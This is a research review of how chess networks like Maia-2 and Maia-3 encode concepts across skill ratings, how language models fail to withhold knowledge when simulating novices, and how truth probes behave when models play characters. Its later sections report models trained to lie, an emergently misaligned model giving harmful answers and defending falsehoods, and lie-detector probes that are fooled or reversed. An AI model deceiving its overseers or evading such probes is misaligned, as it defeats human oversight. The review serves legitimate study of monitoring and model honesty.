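Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position and its total of bonuses and penalties for White's pieces were more readable at some ratings than at others. Three other concepts were equally readable at every rating: whether a player has two bishops, whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen, and whether a capture is possible on the square d3. Jiao and colleagues' list of 172 concepts includes all three, and their study found the same. Their list contains no overall evaluation. The two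 studies therefore agree on the concepts they share.

Whether a player has two bishops and how an engine evaluates the game are both computed from the position, but they differ in what we need to judge them. We can see the bishops by looking. To say who stands better, we have to weigh the bishops against everything else and form an expectation of how the game will go, and that expectation should vary with the players. Maia-2 is also trained to predict the result of the game, so keeping an engine's evaluation in its final state helps it less when both players are weak.

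The evaluation was also easier to read before the attention blocks than after them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the blocks may be adjusting for human players' imperfections. The encoder supplies the same information about the evaluation at every rating, but less of it can be read near the output at low ratings. A probe after the encoder would therefore support the view that the model's knowledge stays fixed as the rating is lowered, while one near the output would support the view that it shrinks.

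This result also makes Jiao and colleagues' probes more informative, because it shows that Maia-2's design didn't guarantee that threats, forks and pins would remain readable at low ratings. The residual stream carries the encoder's output forward, but the attention blocks can still make some information less readable.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* examines networks trained to emulate players of different skill levels and finds that many chess concepts become easier to decode as the emulated skill rises. Simple concepts are clearest in early layers and complex ones in later layers. If each skill level has its own network, as in the original Maia, this is not evidence that lowering the rating of a single network makes concepts harder to decode.

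Information can also become harder to read from a network's layers without the network playing any worse. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for human concepts such as control of the centre reached up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper layers, even though the deeper layers are responsible for its strength. The network apparently converts the position into terms that help it choose a move but match human concepts less closely. When a linear probe can't easily read an evaluation from Maia-2's final state, the network may have discarded the evaluation or may be storing it in a form that the probe can't find.

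### Deeper layers do more of the work at high ratings

Probes detect information in a network but don't show which parts of it produce a move. Litman (2026) looked for those parts of Maia-3 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. The version he used has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares. At 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, he removed the output of each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed.

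He summarised the results as an average depth, weighting each layer by the size of the changes its heads caused. Suppose that removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 at every rating, while removing a head in layer 5 changes it by 0.1 at a low rating and 0.6 at a high one. The average depth is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1)/0.7, or about 2.4, at the low rating and (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.6)/1.2, or 3.5, at the high one. The average is more than a layer deeper at the high rating, even though the head in layer 2 has the same effect at both.

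Litman began with forks that attack the king and queen, and kept only positions in which the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It increased at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces.

The pattern within these averages resembles the example. One head in layer 2 (counting from 0) contributed about the same amount at every rating, and removing it changed the score of a fork by 0.5 to 0.75. It appears to link valuable pieces that stand near each other on a diagonal. For knight forks, two heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, became four to eight times as influential as the rating rose, and accounted for 30% of the total effect by 2500. The head in layer 5 links a valuable piece to the squares from which a knight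 could attack both it and another piece.

Maia-3 played the same fork at ratings of 700 and 2500 in all these positions, but it used different attention heads to compute the move. This complements the finding that Maia-2 encoded the same concepts at two ratings but played different moves. A model that gives the same answer under two conditions may have computed it differently in each.

Between 47% and 69% of the shift, depending on the piece, occurs below a rating of 1100. Maia-2 puts all players below 1100 in one category, so Jiao and colleagues' probes couldn't detect changes within the range where Maia-3 changes fastest.

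As the rating rises, the best alternative to the fork and outright blunders both become less likely, yet the heads that affect their scores also move deeper, by about 0.2 to 0.3 layers. The shift therefore isn't simply a sign of growing confidence in a good move. In a second measure that requires no removal, Litman converted the network's state at each layer directly into move scores and noted where a fork first reached 75% of its final score. This again happened later at higher ratings.

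Litman had predicted the opposite in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 1*, a blog post from earlier in the same project. He expected tactics to become recognisable in earlier layers as the rating rose. A model imitating a strong player might be expected to spot a fork early and have more layers left for using it. He wasn't looking for the result he found, which is a reason to take it seriously.

Removing a head shows its effect on the output but reveals little about what the network encodes. A head in layer 5 might detect the geometry of a knight fork just as well at 700 as at 2500, while later layers use its output less at 700. Litman's measure can also overstate a head's effect on move probabilities, because a move's probability depends on its score relative to other moves' scores. If removing a head lowered every score by the same amount, the measure would show a large effect even though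 the probabilities stayed the same.

His earlier work shows how easily such experiments can mislead. In a smaller version of Maia-3, removing one head lowered the score of knight forks by 2.78, while no other head in its layer had an effect larger than 0.14, so the head looked like a fork detector. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* reports that removing it hardly affected forks by pawns. Apart from supporting the best knight forks, the head's largest effect was to lower the scores of pointless knight moves. He assigns roles to the heads in layers 2, 5 and 7 mostly based on which squares they link, so similar tests could change those roles too.

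### Planning ahead

All 172 concepts in the Maia-2 study describe the current board position. They cover a queen that the opponent can capture now, but not a trap that wins the queen two moves later. Jiao and colleagues left out planning because they wanted labels that a simple program could compute without search, and they propose studying planning next.

A loss of knowledge also seems most likely in planning. A network has to compute future moves before it can represent a later threat, and if players rated 1000 rarely look that far ahead, this computation does little to improve its predictions of their moves. Maia-2's encoder can detect an attack on the board before the rating enters the network, but the rating can affect any planning in the attention blocks.

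Researchers have found signs of planning inside chess networks, so we can test whether that planning changes when a model's rating is lowered. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's network on puzzles whose solutions are at least three moves long. One attention head carries information from the target square of a good future move to the target square of the best current move. Other heads help work out the consequences of future moves. Leela's network learned to play well and takes no rating, so we can't infer from these findings what happens when a rating is lowered.

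Litman's measurements give only indirect evidence about whether the network looks further ahead at high ratings. He compared checkmates in one, two and three moves, and measured how much further the relevant heads moved for the winning move than for the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the deeper heads mainly served to look further ahead, the longer mates should have shown the larger shift. But he measured where the influential heads are, and a network could look further ahead at high ratings without using deeper layers.

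A direct experiment would use positions where the best move works only because of a particular reply and follow-up. Researchers could test whether they can read the follow-up from the network's state at a rating of 1100 as well as at 2000. If they can read it only at 2000, the network still represents the attacks on the board when it imitates a weak player but no longer calculates where those attacks lead.

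## How language models behave when told to know less

Maia-2 learned to make beginners' mistakes from beginners' games. A language model asked to play a novice usually gets only a sentence or a short profile, and must infer from it what such a person wouldn't know. Most studies of these models examine their answers, not their activations. They find two opposite faults: the answers reflect knowledge the novice shouldn't have, and abilities that the role shouldn't change get worse.

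### What a simulated novice has to keep

A model that imitates a pupil who has not learned fractions must still add whole numbers as well as before, read the questions, write answers in the requested form and remember what the teacher has just said. Suppose a real pupil gets 5 of 50 fraction questions and 45 of 50 whole-number questions right. A model that gets 25 of each right has the same total, but a teacher who practised on it would plan the wrong lesson.

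The answer format the teacher asks for is part of the pupil's situation. A pupil who can't add fractions can still follow the instruction "write one number". If the model stops following that instruction when it plays the pupil, its answers will seem to show a misunderstanding that the real pupil doesn't have.

Yuan and colleagues call the difficulty of withholding knowledge the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be broadly capable and to correct its own mistakes, then ask it to imitate someone who lacks both abilities. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits shape its reasoning even when it plays a beginner. They did no experiments, but several other groups have measured how much of the knowledge a model is told to withhold still appears in its output.

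### Ratings of products the character has never heard of

Market researchers now have a single language model answer questionnaires as many different customers, including some who should know nothing about the product. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowledge leakage" for cases where the simulated answer is affected by knowledge that the described person could not have.

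Leakage is hard to detect in ratings because a rating has no correct answer. Asking the character whether it knows the product doesn't help much, since the same model produces that answer. Lee and colleagues instead collected obscure real names in six areas, including food supplements, household chemicals and company brands, and recorded whether the documented facts about each were favourable or unfavourable. They then generated a similar-looking invented twin for each name. The twin of psyllium husk, for example, is "Psyllyer humb". They threw out 697 of 1,158 candidate twins because at least one model in the study answered that it recognised them. The final set had 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable pairs.

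The same character rates both names from 1 to 7. If the model sets aside what it knows, both names are equally unfamiliar and should get about the same rating. Subtracting the twin's rating from the real product's removes the effect of the character's general generosity and, if the names are well matched, of anything the look of the name suggests.

In one test, the prompt stated that the character had never heard of a particular real product, then asked whether the character knew it. Two models each answered 96 such questions, covering 24 products, and never claimed to know one. In a separate, much larger experiment with five commercial models, characters given the same kind of statement rated favourable real products 0.32 points above their twins. The difference was positive for 72 of the 88 products and for all five models, with model averages from 0.19 to 0.41 points. A character's denial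 is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the knowledge.

Unfavourable products seemed at first to show no leakage, since their average difference was only 0.08 points, with a margin of error that included zero. But this average combines opposite effects. For household chemicals, where the question was how safe the product is around the home, characters rated favourable products 0.285 points above their twins and unfavourable ones 0.565 points below. Lee and colleagues divide these differences into a part F, which shifts all real products equally, and a part S, which follows the documented facts:

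F = (0.285 + (−0.565)) / 2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 − (−0.565)) / 2 = 0.425

The effect is 0.285 for favourable products (F + S) and −0.565 for unfavourable ones (F − S), where F is the part common to both and S is the part that changes sign. S is about three times as large as F in magnitude, so most of the effect depends on whether the facts about a product are favourable. Characters who have supposedly never heard of a hazardous chemical rate it as less safe than a chemical that doesn't exist.

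For brands, the question was how likely the character would be to buy from the company. The differences were 0.505 for favourable companies and 0.631 for unfavourable ones, which gives F = 0.568 and S = −0.063. Even the unfavourable companies scored above invented ones. Reading F as familiarity and S as knowledge of the facts assumes that familiarity helps good and bad products equally and that good and bad facts carry equal weight. Lee and colleagues grouped the areas by type of question only after seeing that the average was near zero. The areas differ in their products as well as their questions, so the wording may not be what reverses the effect.

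Some of the difference may come from guessing. "Husk" is an English word and "humb" isn't, so a real shopper who had heard of neither product might also prefer the first. The invented names carry hints too, since twins of favourable products scored 0.79 points higher than twins of unfavourable ones when the prompt described no character. Measuring how much of the 0.32 is leakage would take ratings from people who don't know the products, which the study doesn't include.

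The effect is also small compared with the effect for characters described as experts, who rated favourable products at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. The instruction to know nothing seems to suppress most, but not all, of the model's knowledge.

### Forecasts from a pretended past

Forecasts are easier to check than ratings because they turn out to be right or wrong. To test a model's forecasting without waiting for events to happen, researchers sometimes ask it about past events and tell it to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

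Their prompts set the pretended date at 1 January 2023. For 201 questions, the outcome came before the end of every model's training data, so the models had to forecast as if they hadn't been trained on it. For the other 276, the outcome came later, so the training data didn't include it. Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

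If the pretence worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets. Without the instruction, they did far better on the events they had already seen, and the instruction closed only 48% of this gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily reported events more firmly, which makes that knowledge harder to suppress.

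The remaining gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Either is a large advantage in a test meant to rank forecasters. A forecaster who always says 50% would gain about 0.065 by moving seven percentage points towards the right answer on every question (0.50² − 0.43² = 0.065).

Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The gap was then 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for reasoning models, although in both groups more than 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention anything after the pretended date. In one of the few obvious lapses, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. It wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession, and gave a probability of 100%. But a model can still arrive at the remembered answer without mentioning anything after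 the pretended date, just as a character can deny knowing a product and still rate it too well.

A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly might still show some gap, because an event in 2025 is further from January 2023 than one in late 2023, and so harder to predict. Human forecasters did about equally well on the two sets (0.232 and 0.243), but they made their forecasts in the first two weeks after each question opened, so they didn't have to predict the later events from further away.

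Comparing two models on the same questions avoids the problem. On events from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data cover that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data end in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither had seen, their scores were similar, at 0.23 and 0.21, so DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 events doesn't come from better forecasting.

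### Weak students who pass the exam

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the American SAT. They asked each model to answer normally, then as a weak, an average and a strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. These are some of the results on the medical exam:

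| Model | No role | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better when told to act as weak students than when given no role. Llama 2, one of the oldest and least accurate models in the study, had the largest drop, at 5.5 points.

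Li and colleagues said little in their prompts about what a weak student is like because they wanted to see how the models understood the idea on their own. The results show that a label such as "weak student" has almost no effect on these models' scores, but they don't show what effect a detailed profile could have. Examples of real students' mistakes might have produced a larger change.

Models and students find different questions hard, so lowering a model's score wouldn't be enough to make it imitate a weak student. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten of the models. When Li and colleagues ranked the questions by how often the models failed them, the correlation with the ranking from human results was 0.13 for the medical exam and 0.39 for SAT maths, where 1 would mean the same order. A model that made more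 of its own usual errors would often fail different questions from the ones a weak student would fail.

### Writing down what the pupil knows

Yuan and colleagues call the description of a simulated pupil's knowledge that they want from developers an epistemic state specification. They define five levels of detail:

| Level | What the developer specifies |
|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing definite about the pupil's knowledge |
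| E1 | A fixed list of things the pupil does not know |
| E2 | A measure of progress that changes what the pupil can do |
| E3 | The misconceptions that produce the pupil's errors |
| E4 | Knowledge and learning fitted to data from real pupils |

To qualify for a level, a system must also meet the requirements of every level below it, starting with E1. For E3, developers must also show that a misconception produces similar errors across related problems. Maia-2 was trained on data from real players, but it wouldn't reach even E1 because nobody has listed what its 1100-rated player doesn't know. The levels measure how explicit a specification is, not how well the system predicts people.

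GPTeach lets new teaching assistants practise on simulated programming students, and is at level E1. Its prompts give each student a specific confusion, such as mixing up recursion and iteration, but the students still sometimes solved the problem too quickly.

MATHVC, a simulated maths classroom at level E3, does more to enforce the limits. It stores the structure of a problem and makes an altered copy for each simulated pupil, for instance one with a variable missing. The language model must base the pupil's replies on this copy. If a reply mentions the missing variable, a controller blocks it or has the model write another.

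This catches knowledge that appears in the words of a reply. It would help less with the leakage in the product ratings and the forecasts, where the model mentions nothing forbidden and the knowledge only shifts a number. A simulated pupil could likewise use knowledge it isn't supposed to have to choose the right option in a multiple-choice test, without giving a reason.

Another E3 system, Generative Students, simulates answers to multiple-choice questions. It labels each concept as mastered, unknown or confused with a specific other concept, so that a wrong answer should reflect the stated confusion. The order of question difficulty was much the same for the simulated students as for real ones. This match was closer than the one the exam study got with a bare label, though the two studies used different subjects and models.

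### Training on real learners' records

Developers can also train a model on what particular learners did. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, first on the pooled records of 100 to 200 learners in a subject and then on the records of one person. This produced a separate simulator for each of 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students.

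For chess and maths, the first test was how often the simulator gave the same move or answer as the real learner. For English, it was how closely the simulator's essays matched the learner's own rate and types of error. The simulator was compared with a baseline and with GPT-5.4, which was prompted with information about the learner. The baseline was Maia-2 for chess and the untrained Qwen model for maths and English.

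| Subject | Baseline | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| English error profile | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Maths answers | 0.492 | 0.612 | 0.638 |

Training made the most difference in chess, where StudentSim matched more than twice as many of the players' moves as GPT-5.4. It also beat Maia-2, whose only information about a player is their rating. In one position, three players each chose a different move. StudentSim predicted all three moves, while Maia-2 predicted the same move for every player.

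In English and maths, the gains over GPT-5.4 were only 0.05 and 0.03. The English score is the more direct evidence about types of error, and a prompted GPT-5.4 scored no higher on it than an untrained model with four billion parameters. The maths score is harder to interpret because it counts correct and incorrect answers together, so a model that never makes a mistake scores 0.60 when imitating a student who gets 60% of the questions right.

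A second test concerned learning. The simulator was given a problem, the student's wrong answer and a tutor's explanation, and had to answer again. StudentSim scored 0.91 in chess and 0.92 in maths, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 for GPT-5.4. But Yang and colleagues marked answers against the correct solution, regardless of what the real student would have done next. In one example, the tutor only asks questions about a chess position and never names the right square, yet StudentSim finds the engine's best move, which a real player who had just blundered there might miss.

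A simulated pupil with a perfect score on this test would understand every explanation the first time. Yuan and colleagues warn against this because teachers who practise on simulated pupils that master a concept after one hint may learn to rely on hints. Yang and colleagues want a simulator that can reward an AI tutor for good explanations, and responsiveness is useful for that purpose. But a high score is weak evidence that the model holds back what the student doesn't know, and could even be evidence against it.

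StudentSim also gives each student a separate small set of additional weights, so a difference between two simulated students may come from the training, as it may with two of the original Maia's networks.

### Base models and typical human errors

Nearly all of these experiments used models further trained as assistants. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that base models, which have only learned to predict text, simulate people better. Like the persona selection model, their account treats a base model as a mixture of possible authors, and assistant training as narrowing that mixture towards one helpful character. If three in ten of the pupils who might have written a piece of homework add square roots wrongly, an ideal base model should add them wrongly three times in ten.

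Their experiments with conversations support part of this. In one task, a simulated user had a private list of wishes for a trip, such as outdoor seating. The assistant opened by asking how the user was. The human user and the base model replied that they were fine, but the assistant-trained model announced several of its wishes at once. Across the models they tested, assistant-trained simulators expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as people or base models did. This shows the same difficulty in leaving something out, though it isn't leakage, because the character knows its own wishes.

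Kang and colleagues are more cautious about knowledge. They report that base models reproduce many false beliefs and faulty methods typical of people, usually at lower rates than people do. They also say that base models, like assistants, struggle to "unknow" things when they play a less educated character. They give no error rates for these observations. One plausible reason for the lower rates is that published text contains more correct solutions than pupils' exercise books do.

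They propose using a second model as a supervisor. It would estimate the probability that a person with the given background knows a certain fact, and let the base model use the fact at that rate. If 20% of such people would know a formula, the supervisor would accept an answer that relies on it one time in five and otherwise request one that doesn't. This would correct the rates if the supervisor can accurately estimate what novices know and detect when an answer depends on the formula. The forecasting results suggest that such dependence is hard to detect.

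### Abilities that a role should not change

The opposite fault occurs when a role worsens behavior unrelated to it. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and made a second version of each without the role. Both versions included the same extra instructions, such as to use no commas, write exactly eight sentences or end with a given phrase. A program checked whether the model followed them.

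With the role, the share of responses that followed every instruction fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. GPT-5.4 went from 78% to 58%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 89% to 60%. A moderate rise in failures on individual instructions can produce a fall this large. If a request has three independent instructions and the model follows each 92% of the time, it follows all three in 78% of responses. At 83.5% each, it follows all three in 58%.

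The roles also had some of the effect that users want. Another language model scored the answers for expert-level content, and the scores rose clearly in six of the eight models. Longer answers don't explain why the models followed instructions less often, because adjusting for length left the result almost unchanged. Compliance fell more for instructions about the content of the text than for instructions about its outer form. The role may bring writing habits that compete with such instructions. For example, a cardiologist's guideline normally contains many commas, which conflicts with an instruction to avoid them.

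All these roles came from users who mostly wanted an expert, so playing a novice may not do the same damage. But the experiment shows that adding a role to a prompt can substantially change how well a model follows simple instructions, which ought to stay fixed. If novice roles have a similar effect, some of a simulated pupil's failures will come from role-playing itself rather than from the gaps in knowledge the pupil is supposed to have.

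Irrelevant details in a persona can also affect performance. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, giving them names such as Gustavo or Yumi, or telling them that their favourite colour was green. This significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, usually for the worse and in one case by almost 30 points. These figures compare the worst-performing of twelve names or six colours with no persona, so a typical name or colour does less harm. The models date from 2024, but the larger ones were no more robust than the smaller.

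The details that should matter had little effect. On average, each step up in stated education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, so the trend predicts a difference of about 3.5 points over the five steps from "uneducated" to a graduate education. The difference would surely be much larger among real people answering university-level questions in physics or law. Each step towards the right subject added 0.2 points, and each step in specialisation, such as from mathematics to abstract algebra, added 0.8.

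Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to fix both faults with better prompts. One prompt told the model to match the stated level of knowledge and ignore irrelevant details. Another method had the model answer without a persona first and then revise that answer in character. These methods made the two largest models, each with at least 70 billion parameters, less sensitive to names and colours, but made the smaller models worse.

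None of the methods consistently brought performance closer to the stated expertise, and the revision method often weakened the link between the two. Luz de Araujo and colleagues think the model anchors on its first answer. Once it has written a correct solution, it tends to keep it, even when it next plays an uneducated character. The ordinary answer protects abilities that should stay fixed, but it also puts knowledge the novice should lack into the prompt.

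## What language models represent as true while playing a character

A model playing Charles Darwin will assert that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, but its answer doesn't show whether it still represents the claim as false. Researchers test this with truth probes, linear probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Two studies from 2026 applied such probes to models in character, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models instructed to play historical figures still represented the figures' mistakes as false. In the other, a few turns of role-play reversed the probe's scores for statements about the conversation's topic.

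### What a truth probe measures

The usual training data are short statements on simple subjects, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". The probe learns weights that give true statements higher scores than false ones. Researchers often summarise its accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe always scores the true statement higher, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always scores the false statement higher.

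A language model usually gives true statements a higher probability than false ones. True statements also fit better with the surrounding text, and they are what people want an assistant to say. A probe trained on simple facts could be tracking any of these properties rather than truth. Role-play separates these properties from truth. When a model plays a flat-earther, "the Earth is flat" becomes both the likelier answer and the one the instructions call for.

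In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on sums with a required answer format. Their prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B for the value of 7 + 6 in square brackets. They then compared the probes' scores for "(13)", the right answer in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", the wrong answer in the right brackets. Eight of the nine probes built to earlier designs tended to score the wrong answer as more truthful, so they were partly tracking whether an answer follows instructions.

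A probe can even give reversed scores while the truth remains easy to read. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases can't distinguish them. Jayabahu applied such a probe to a Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. Its AUROC on those lies was 0.006, an almost complete reversal. But a second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, ranked the true values perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's scores were not evidence that the model had lost the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only be reading a retained copy of the value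 in the prompt.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found something similar for facts a model has to know from its training. They asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as definitions and empirical facts, did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including the dishonest statements, did well on every kind. The activations therefore contain a general truth signal that narrower training misses. But the model may not rely on that signal, since pushing the activations along it made the answers slightly worse.

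### Historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 characters from the past: ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since all of the statements are false today, a role that affects the two sets differently is not just making falsehoods in general look more or less true.

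Their probe learned from 1,600 plain statements. To score a new statement, they placed it in the user's message and read the activations at its last token. They gave models a character in four ways:

- Prompting describes the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- In-context learning puts up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt without naming the character.
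- Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training starts from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer answers that fit this account over its own out-of-character ones, then trains on descriptions that it writes of itself as the character.

Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character in every test, and persona fine-tuning did so 98% of the time. So a failure to adopt the role can't explain the probe's results in those two cases. The 32 biographical facts made the model identify itself as the character only about half the time.

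Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model that had been trained on bad medical advice and then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. This model serves as a comparison because nobody had asked it to play a character.

Their first measure is a scale on which 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. They also tested how firmly the models held to a false claim. In one test they replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

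| Training | Shift from "false" towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods the character would have believed scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. True statements the character would have accepted scored 0.86. Plausible errors from past centuries evidently score well above ordinary falsehoods even when the model isn't playing a character, and fine-tuning raised their scores only slightly.

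The three shifts were measured in different ways, which makes them harder to compare. The figure for character training is how much further believed falsehoods moved than rejected ones at layer 30 of the network. At layer 56 the same difference was 0.20, while for persona fine-tuning it was below 0.04. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56 and from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Sturgeon and colleagues did check that the amount of training doesn't explain the contrast. When they fine-tuned Llama on about 7,000 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, her false beliefs moved by 0.17. Fine-tuning on the same amount of bad medical advice moved the statements about atrocities by 0.44.

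The probe's scores also don't always match which claims a model defends. The misaligned model defended false claims of every kind, including simple factual errors like "Paris is the capital city of Germany", even though the probe's scores for such errors had hardly changed. Its persistence was therefore partly a general tendency not to retract false claims. In the models with persona fine-tuning, probe scores matched the defended claims better, though still only loosely. These models defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

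Character training also changes the direction in the activations that best separates true from false, which makes the shift harder to measure. At layer 56, a probe retrained on the character's own activations gives a shift of 0.20, while the original probe gives only 0.04. Keeping the original direction and resetting only the 0 and 1 points of the scale gives 0.39. The shift is positive by every method, but its size depends heavily on the method.

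### The gap between believed and rejected falsehoods

The second measure is the gap between how far a role moves one set of falsehoods and how far it moves the other, in the probe's raw units. These are log-odds, so a fall of 1 divides the probe's odds that a statement is true by about 2.7. At layer 56 the gap was 0.86 under prompting, 0.93 after persona fine-tuning, 0.56 after character training and 0.46 with 32 biographical facts. Under prompting it was positive for all 15 characters.

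A gap of 0.86 sounds like a large change in what the model represents as true. The separate changes, which are available for layer 30, show where such a gap comes from:

| Statements | Change under prompting | Change after persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False, and the character would believe them | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and the character would reject them | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True, and the character would accept them | −1.61 | −1.00 |
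| True, but about the modern world | −1.73 | −1.18 |

Every kind of statement scored lower once the model was in character. Falsehoods that the character believed fell least, but they stayed below the range of true statements. This is the main reason Sturgeon and colleagues call role-play shallow. They also point to the low rate at which the fine-tuned models defended the character's errors. Only character training, not prompting, significantly lowered the scores of truths rejected in the character's era relative to truths accepted then. It also raised the rate at which Llama denied modern truths by 37.5 percentage points.

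The table can also be read as showing that prompting brings the character's believed falsehoods somewhat closer to the accepted truths, though they still score lower. Prompting lowered the scores of the accepted truths by 1.61 and those of the believed falsehoods by only 0.91, which narrowed the gap by 0.70. The study relies on differences between scores because any added prompt can shift all of a probe's scores at once.

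Some of the gap doesn't depend on the character. At layer 30, the gap was 0.88 with 32 facts about the right person in the prompt, 0.67 with facts about the other characters, and 0.33 with general encyclopedia-style facts. But on the smaller model in the study, Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They trained their probe on yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself, with each question answered both ways. They read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, so a negative result means the probe scored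 the wrong answer higher.

When the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation contained a few deliberately wrong answers, the probe's scores reversed, even for basic science questions. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe was tracking which answer suited the conversation, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data, labelled according to the real facts. The retrained probe was much better suited to distinguishing true answers from the ones the conversation called for.

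They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the improved probe ranked the wrong answers higher on questions about the topic, while it continued to rank answers to general questions correctly. Gemma's own accuracy followed the same pattern:

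| Questions | Before any conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The consciousness questions are an awkward test of truth because they include whether the model has subjective experiences, and the study counts a denial as correct. The scores also reversed on the chakra questions, which are less ambiguous. The change was similar when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying someone else's words.

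The scores can also move back quickly. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that they are conscious and the other that they aren't, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. In the chakra conversation, one further exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers undid much but not all of the change. This suggests that the conversation had not replaced what the model knows.

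Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. After the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores for related questions barely moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name moved them somewhat more. A false claim in the text is therefore not enough to reverse the probe. It seems to matter whether the model made the claim in its own voice or in an openly fictional story.

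The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. Larger models may adapt their representations more, or the smallest one may follow a long conversation less well.

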